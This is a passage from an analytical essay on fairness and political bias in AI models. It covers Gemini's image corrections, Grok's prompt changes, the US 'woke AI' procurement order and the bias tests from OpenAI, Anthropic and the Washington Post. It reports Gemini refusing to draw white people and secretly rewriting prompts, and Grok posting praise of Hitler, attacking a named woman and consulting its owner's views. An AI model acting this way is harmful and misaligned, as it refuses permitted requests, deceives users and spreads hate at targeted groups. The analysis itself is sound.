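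Nizam and Davis let the user choose the target. Their system records that choice and varies the prompts to match. For a doctor in the US, it can look up the demographics of the profession. When it finds no reliable statistics, as for "a smiling person", it gives equal shares to six skin types unless the user asks for something else. It would probably do the same for a dog walker.

Somebody therefore still has to set a default for users who don't choose, and people tend to keep defaults. In one of the savings studies, most automatically enrolled workers kept the standard contribution of 3% of pay, a rate that fewer than 1% of earlier employees had picked. Sunstein and Thaler also considered making everyone choose, but pointed out that many people would rather not. Similarly, few users would want to answer questions about demographics before getting a picture of a dog walker.

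*Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on a later image model, includes a less demanding measure, which counts how many prompts produce pictures that all fall into the same category of perceived age, gender or skin tone. A developer can reduce that number without choosing an exact share for each group. Wanting variety is still a value choice, but people who disagree about the right percentages could agree on it.

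The *Imagen 3* report distinguishes details that a prompt specifies, which the model should depict accurately, from those it leaves open, which the model has to fill in. Unlike the dog walker prompt, a request for a German soldier in 1943 specifies details that largely determine what the person should look like. Someone could support any of the four targets for dog walkers and still agree that none of them applies here. Drawing these soldiers as white is not a skew that needs correcting.

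Political questions differ in the same way. Whether taxes should rise is an open question, like the dog walker's appearance, but evidence can mostly settle whether the left or the right has committed more political violence since 2016, once people agree on what to count. xAI's July prompt led Grok to associate the left with more violent incidents, which was the same kind of mistake Gemini made with the soldiers.

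### Standards that people could accept

Even if no option is neutral, some may be easier to justify than others to the people they affect. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, focuses on this kind of justification in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He argues that even someone who found the true moral theory couldn't expect to convince everyone else, so building AI around it would impose it on people who reasonably disagreed. He says developers should instead look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

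Gabriel discusses three ways to find such principles. One is to look for those, such as human rights, that different traditions already support for their own reasons. Another is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. The third is to combine people's actual views, for example through voting and public debate.

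The veil of ignorance gives fairly clear answers in some of these cases. People who didn't know their own race would struggle to choose between 14 and 57 white dog walkers. But they would probably reject a generator with an inherited skew so strong that it almost never showed people like them, and also one that, like Gemini, refused to draw people like them on request. People who didn't know their own politics would probably want an even-handed chatbot, one that treats opposing views with equal quality, depth and willingness to answer.

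The main difficulty, which Gabriel himself raises, is that people can agree on a word without agreeing on what it requires. He cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found broad support for five principles, including fairness, but substantial disagreement about what they mean. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Voting has problems too, because social choice theory has shown that any consistent method of combining individual preferences into a group decision breaks at least one mild condition of reasonableness.

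These are serious problems for anyone who wants a single correct target, but a standard can be useful by ruling things out. Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil would want to prohibit actions that benefit nobody. That prohibition would cover false pictures of soldiers, which served neither Google nor its users. Nearly everyone would also reject a chatbot that praises Hitler.

Some ways for a company to choose its principles are also fairer than others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes efforts to draw up principles with representative samples of the public, or with the communities most affected. Neither Google nor xAI described such an effort when explaining its failures. Musk asked X users for "divisive facts", but his request reached only people who followed him closely enough to reply.

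It is better to judge a skew or a correction by whether the developer can justify it to the people it affects than by who created it. Developers then have to meet the same standard whether they leave a skew in place or correct it.

### Aim, method and result

It helps to separate each company's aim, method and result when judging the corrections to Gemini and Grok. Much of the dispute treats each correction as a single decision.

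| | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Show a range of people when a request leaves their appearance open | Defer less to the media and make politically incorrect claims if well substantiated |
| Method | Very probably, hidden words added to requests | Lines in a published prompt, and possibly training |
| Unwanted result | False historical pictures and refusals to draw white people | Antisemitic posts, after a code change that xAI says restored old instructions |

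Google and xAI chose their aims, so they can be accused of imposing them. That accusation is weak against Google, which at least meant users to be able to override its default, since Raghavan wrote that Gemini should follow a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" exactly. xAI's aim is harder to judge as a whole. Telling a chatbot not to treat a newspaper's opinions as its own is easy to defend to users of any party, but moving it away from well-supported facts because they sound left-wing is not. Musk's complaint about Grok's answer on political violence suggests that he wanted some of the second kind of change too.

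The charge against Google is strongest when it concerns method. Even users who liked the idea of varied dog walkers had reason to object to a company changing their words without telling them. This complaint applies much less to xAI's published lines, since anyone could read and criticise them. The published prompt did not include the old instructions, but if xAI's account is true, the company didn't know it was using them.

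The charge of imposing values fits the unwanted results poorly, because a company can hardly impose values it doesn't hold. Gemini's false soldiers and Grok's praise of Hitler are better evidence of carelessness. The charge is stronger if the company foresaw the results. Ivanković and Moles argue that when people can reliably predict a side effect, it makes little moral difference whether they intend it or merely foresee it. They also cite experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people often judged a foreseen harm much as they would an intended one. If Solana's sources were right that staff had warned about "overdiversification" before the launch, Google was closer to choosing the false pictures than its apology suggests. If Google only failed to test for them, it was negligent, which is a different fault from imposing its values.

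Grok's rightward shift on matters of opinion was roughly what Musk had asked for, so xAI has to defend it as part of its aim rather than treat it as an unwanted result.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An image generator must give any person it draws a particular appearance, though it can vary appearances across several pictures. A chatbot has more ways to avoid taking a political position. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes four: refusing to answer, giving related information instead, presenting every reasonable view, and answering while labelling the answer as biased. None is completely neutral. Refusing can favour whichever side is already stronger, presenting every view can make a weak one look as credible as a strong one, and even a moderate answer is a political position. But Fisher and colleagues think that neutrality comes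 in degrees and that these methods can bring a chatbot closer to it.

xAI therefore had more alternatives to taking a side than Google did, which makes a one-sided push harder to excuse. It also matters more in text, because Fisher and colleagues cite studies in which politically biased models influenced users' opinions and decisions.

The worst outputs also differed in severity. Gemini's false pictures were offensive and misleading, but they appeared in private conversations and became public mainly because users posted them. Grok posted in public, and it attacked a woman by her supposed name when she hadn't asked it for anything. In Foot's and Quinn's terms, that is much closer to doing harm than to failing to prevent it. A developer needs much stronger safeguards before it loosens the restrictions on a system that can do this. But the severity of the posts doesn't show that xAI wanted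 them.

The third difference is Musk's personal involvement. As far as is known, Google's staff didn't consult the public about the rule on dog walkers, but people can defend or attack it without knowing who wrote it. That is harder with some of the changes to Grok. For example, Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation was changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's own main worries. It is hard to see how he could justify that change to users who worry more about something else.

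## What did governments and developers do afterwards, and did it settle the dispute?

Google and xAI had each decided how a fair model should behave. In July 2025 the US government began setting its own standard for the models it buys. That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in their own models.

### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on federal AI purchases, on 23 July 2025, fifteen days after Grok praised Hitler. Its first example is "one major AI model" that had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Trump didn't name the model, but it was plainly Gemini. He left out Grok's posts, which were much more recent.

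The order blames the pictures on "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which usually refers to programmes for including under-represented groups. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and admit uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments in a model's answers unless users ask for those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem must pay for its model's removal.

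The rule bans "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments, so a company could break it by trying to offset an inherited left-wing lean. The ban doesn't clearly cover a company that leaves the lean alone, because that company hasn't encoded anything on purpose.

The order also makes an exception for judgments that users can see, and vendors may meet it by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. Under that exception, xAI's published instruction about politically incorrect claims would be easier to defend than the words Google hid from users.

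The order's main rule covers models that write text, so it doesn't apply to the order's main example, an image generator. Agencies decide for themselves whether to apply the principles to image generators.

### From the order to contracts

The White House budget office issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The guidance repeated both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI" from the second. Agencies had until March 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing rules. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the guidance there where practicable. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

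Every vendor of a language model has to supply an acceptable use policy, a document or "card" describing the model, resources for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about content filters, bias tests, changes made to satisfy foreign governments, and system prompts. Disclosing system prompts is therefore optional, although hidden instructions had caused much of the suspicion about Gemini.

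Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, argued in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that the guidance left too much to vendors, because companies may test their own models and nobody has specified how detailed a model card must be. xAI released Grok 4 without a card. The card it published later acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what xAI was doing to reduce it, and the Grok 4.1 card doesn't contain the word "bias".

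The order and the guidance are both still in force in late 2026, but agencies have applied them differently. In May, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) set out mandatory procedures for its contracting staff. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted a contract clause in March 2026 that named DEI as a dogma AI systems must not favour, according to *What GSA’s new draft AI procurement clause could mean* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Fox Rothschild. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected to a revised draft, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

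The latest version of the GSA's AI acquisition clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that puts accuracy and objectivity first. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend one at any time. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the cuts with "Hallelujah" and said they showed that the old requirement was technically and contractually unworkable (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

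The Pentagon kept the original language. In a memo of 20 October, it told its buyers that compliance with the order and the guidance is mandatory and gave them model contract terms to adapt, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

### Grok at the Pentagon

xAI had become a Pentagon supplier before Trump signed the order. On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok's worst posts, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

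Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, objected to the Pentagon's contract with xAI in September. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), from her office, cites Grok's antisemitic posts, factual errors and weak safety filters. She also suspected favouritism, because Musk had recently worked for the government and a former Pentagon contracting official said the contract "came out of nowhere". She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk, what xAI would do under it, and who would be accountable if Grok caused a failure.

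All four companies got the same ceiling, so the amount alone doesn't suggest that Musk received special treatment. The official's remark is more troubling, since other companies had reportedly been under consideration for months. But it is one person's account, and Warren asked whether Musk had been involved without presenting evidence that he was.

The Pentagon later gave Grok a larger role. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join Google's AI inside the department's network. Democratic senators then wrote to him, again raising the 2025 posts (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). The Pentagon also agreed that month to allow Grok into classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren responded in March, citing reports that the National Security Agency had found security concerns with Grok that other models didn't share (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren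 Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok*, 2026). By then she was mainly worried about leaks and weak safeguards rather than political slant.

Hickok's group and its allies told the budget office that buying or using Grok broke Trump's order because Grok was "neither objective nor neutral". They cited its statements about "white genocide" in South Africa and others casting doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, had told senators that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote that, as of March 2026, the administration had imposed no such consequences and was expanding its use of Grok.

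The guidance gave it room to do so, because agencies have to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". xAI had signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply Grok across the government for 42 cents per agency. The public can't see the results of any tests agencies may have run on Grok, so outsiders don't know whether it met the two principles or was never tested against them.

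### The government's definition of neutrality

The order is itself a correction that reflects its author's values. It counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI. Under that definition, a developer that makes pictures of dog walkers more racially varied is acting on an ideology, while one that leaves most of the walkers white is not. Trump was entitled to take that view, but it assumes that only corrections impose values, which is the point in dispute.

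The choice of examples has a similar effect. Trump condemned pictures from February 2024 but ignored much more hateful posts from two weeks before his order. The order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI. Academics study both, and a truthful answer about their research has to use these terms, so a vendor could find it hard to obey both of the order's principles at once.

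President Biden had wanted nearly the opposite correction to Trump's. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* notes that Biden's order on AI warned of systems that reproduced existing inequities and discrimination, and describes Trump's view as "the inverse". A company that followed each government's idea of bias in turn would have had to adjust its model in one direction and then in the other.

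The best defence of the order is that it governs only what the government buys. Trump wrote that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate" how private AI models work. Any large customer may specify what it wants, and civil servants have good reason to avoid a partisan tool because they serve people of every party. But a company may not want to maintain a separate model for one customer, and the government's terms could then affect the answers everyone gets.

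The Electronic Privacy Information Center and three allied groups told the GSA in August that terms such as "objectivity" were too vague to measure, according to EPIC (2026). The government would judge compliance with its own tests, and developers might adjust their models to please whichever administration was in office. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean whatever officials decided to call ideological. A future left-wing administration could use the same phrase against conservative answers.

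There is little evidence so far that the pressure has worked. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed significantly as Washington's politics shifted. Grok's owner had been demanding such changes anyway.

The day after Grok's antisemitic posts, a Turkish court blocked some of its content for insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, among others. A rule against insulting the president protects the person in power more openly than a rule against "dogmas" does, but both let officials decide which answers are unacceptable. Poland, whose prime minister Grok had also insulted, said it would report xAI to the European Commission. European regulators later opened an investigation, and some Asian countries temporarily removed Grok from the market, but mainly over sexualised images of real people.

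The GSA's October wording is easier to justify than the original order, because people in either party could accept requests for accuracy and for acknowledgment of uncertainty. It would be easier still if the government published its tests for "ideological content" and ran them on answers from both sides.

### OpenAI's five versions of each question

Developers had begun to respond before the order. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated topics because of the kinds of text available on the internet. It wanted Llama to explain both sides of contentious issues, and reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7% for an earlier model. Musk had a similar explanation for Grok's leanings, but he asked the public for "divisive facts", while Meta described its aim as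 balance.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a more elaborate test. The company chose 100 topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural disputes. For each topic, it wrote a neutral question, a calm and an angry liberal one, and a calm and an angry conservative one. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The angry liberal question asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the angry conservative one describes the country as "being invaded".

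A second model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political anger
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI combined these into a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Even the reference answers it wrote to help develop the grading rules didn't score 0. Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. They did well on calm questions and worse on angry ones, with angry liberal questions producing more bias than angry conservative ones.

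OpenAI holds that a neutral model may match the user's tone but should keep the same reasoning, coverage and facts whatever the slant of the question. This aim is reasonable and covers more than a left-right score would. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argued that the paper was about something other than the objectivity OpenAI claimed for it. Most of the five faults do concern how the model behaves towards the user. Only the fourth directly addresses answers that lean the same way no matter who asks. To spot such answers, the grader has to decide which views are legitimate. If it shares the tested model's leanings, which is likely when both come from the same company, it may miss some of those leanings.

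OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in 500 were political, OpenAI's figure would allow for bias in up to 5% of political replies.

### Anthropic's pairs

Anthropic published its test a month later, as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", Fortune (2025) noted. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a simpler design, in which a model gets two requests on the same subject from opposing sides, such as one to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. The model answers each separately, and a grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the answers. The budget office's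 December guidance gives pairs of political prompts as an example of a bias test.

The main measure is even-handedness, which here also requires similarly strong evidence in both answers. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also records whether an answer acknowledges the opposing view and whether the model refused. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories and jokes.

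On Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%. Meta and Anthropic used different questions, so their refusal rates don't necessarily conflict, but Llama 4's success on Meta's own measure did not carry over to Anthropic's.

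Anthropic had an obvious conflict of interest, since Claude was grading Anthropic's own products. It checked a sample with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of judgments about even-handedness, and the overall results were broadly similar. Human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time in a comparable exercise. Claude and GPT-5 differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude failed such pairs because the other answer gave its side a proper argument. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether an evasive answer counts as equal treatment. It probably shouldn't, because the user who gets it hasn't received what they asked for.

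Equal treatment also suits some questions better than others. Equally strong essays for each side are fair when the topic is school vouchers, but they would mislead readers about whether vaccines cause autism, because the evidence there isn't equal. Anthropic separately tells Claude to stay factually accurate, but a grader that checks for similar strength of evidence could penalise Claude for doing so.

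Anthropic also described how it tries to make Claude even-handed. During post-training, it rewards answers that fit certain written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could tell whether Claude is liberal or conservative. Anthropic repeats the aim of even-handedness in Claude's system prompt. People at Anthropic chose these corrections, just as people at xAI chose theirs, but people who disagree about politics could accept that trait more easily than an instruction to be politically incorrect.

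### Thirty words from each chatbot

In June 2026 The Washington Post published a test in which several of these models looked much less balanced. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), the newspaper asked six models the questions that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had written for their study of perceived slant. It used the developer interface and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. To check that the answers were stable, the Post asked every question five more times and had an AI model classify the results. The AI model's classifications matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

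GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. It argued for higher taxes on the wealthy, government health insurance for everyone and abolishing the Electoral College. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the other figures. The table compares them with Anthropic's scores for earlier models from the same companies.

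| Company | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test | Only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

The companies rank in the same order in both tests, but with only four companies, that would happen by chance one time in 24. The percentages fit a set of 30 questions, so the gap between Grok and Claude is a single question. The companies' scores also span only 8 points in Anthropic's test, compared with 73 in the Post's.

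Much of that difference probably comes from the prompts. Most of Anthropic's requests specify a side, and the test measures whether the model serves both sides equally well. The Post's questions leave the side open, so the answers show the model's default. A chatbot can write an excellent essay for either party and still favour one when the user doesn't specify a side. Similarly, an image generator can draw a Black doctor on request but a white one by default.

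OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the results and that ChatGPT is objective by default. Google couldn't reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic said the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room to give context. Grok's owner didn't reply.

Anthropic's objection has some merit, because 30 words leave room for only a sentence or two. The Post also used the developer interface, which bypasses the companies' own instructions. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* explains that the company's system prompts give Claude guidance on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai, and those prompts don't apply in the developer interface. But Gemini nearly always gave both sides within the same 30-word limit. The limit may have exaggerated the other models' leanings, but it can't fully explain them.

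Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning ones more often. On transgender rights it gave only the right-leaning side, which matches Musk's stated position, and The Decoder suspected deliberate intervention. That is possible, but one matching answer is weak evidence, particularly since a Grok model once looked up Musk's views without being told to. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones, so Gab evidently did not remove the lean Arya inherited.

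Gemini's balanced answers can make a position with little respectable support look like one side of an ordinary debate. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, that doing so could strengthen the economy. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that neutrality is only one of the values people care about, and that she worried more about harm to vulnerable groups.

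### Which complaints the remedies answer

None of this settled the dispute, because the remedies address different complaints. Publishing prompts mainly helps with the complaint about concealment. When xAI changed Grok 4's instructions on 15 July 2025, Willison could read the new lines the same day, and he later saw xAI add "even when asked" to the instruction telling Grok not to search for its own identity. Gemini users couldn't follow Google's changes this way in 2024. Anthropic also publishes Claude's prompt, and its list of Claude's traits reveals a little about post-training, which a prompt can't show.

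Disclosing a chatbot's instructions works only if the disclosure is complete, and xAI's was incomplete when Grok praised Hitler. Disclosure shows users what to object to, but it does not make an instruction fair.

Bias tests address one-sidedness, and they are more convincing when outsiders can run them. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so a critic who disagrees with its idea of fairness can change the instructions and repeat the test. Its method would also suit the complaint that Gemini refused to draw white people, since a tester could ask for a white family and a Black family in otherwise identical words and compare the results. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests cover only text, so they don't measure the fault in image generation that started the argument over Gemini. As Timoneda points out, both tests also vary the slant of a single message and not the user, so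 they can miss a chatbot that adjusts its politics to the person over a long conversation.

Companies accused of overriding users usually respond by giving them more control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would try to make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible, but that the real solution was personalisation, because "neutral" means different things to different people. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings for tone and standing instructions, and says these "don't change the facts". It also reports feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, which is more consultation than Google or xAI described after their failures.

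Letting users control the output works better for pictures of dog walkers, which mislead nobody, than for political facts. Someone who sets a chatbot to give answers that match their politics may also get a version of climate science slanted the same way, unless the developer keeps the facts fixed. To do that, the developer has to decide which claims are facts, and some users will see that decision as political.
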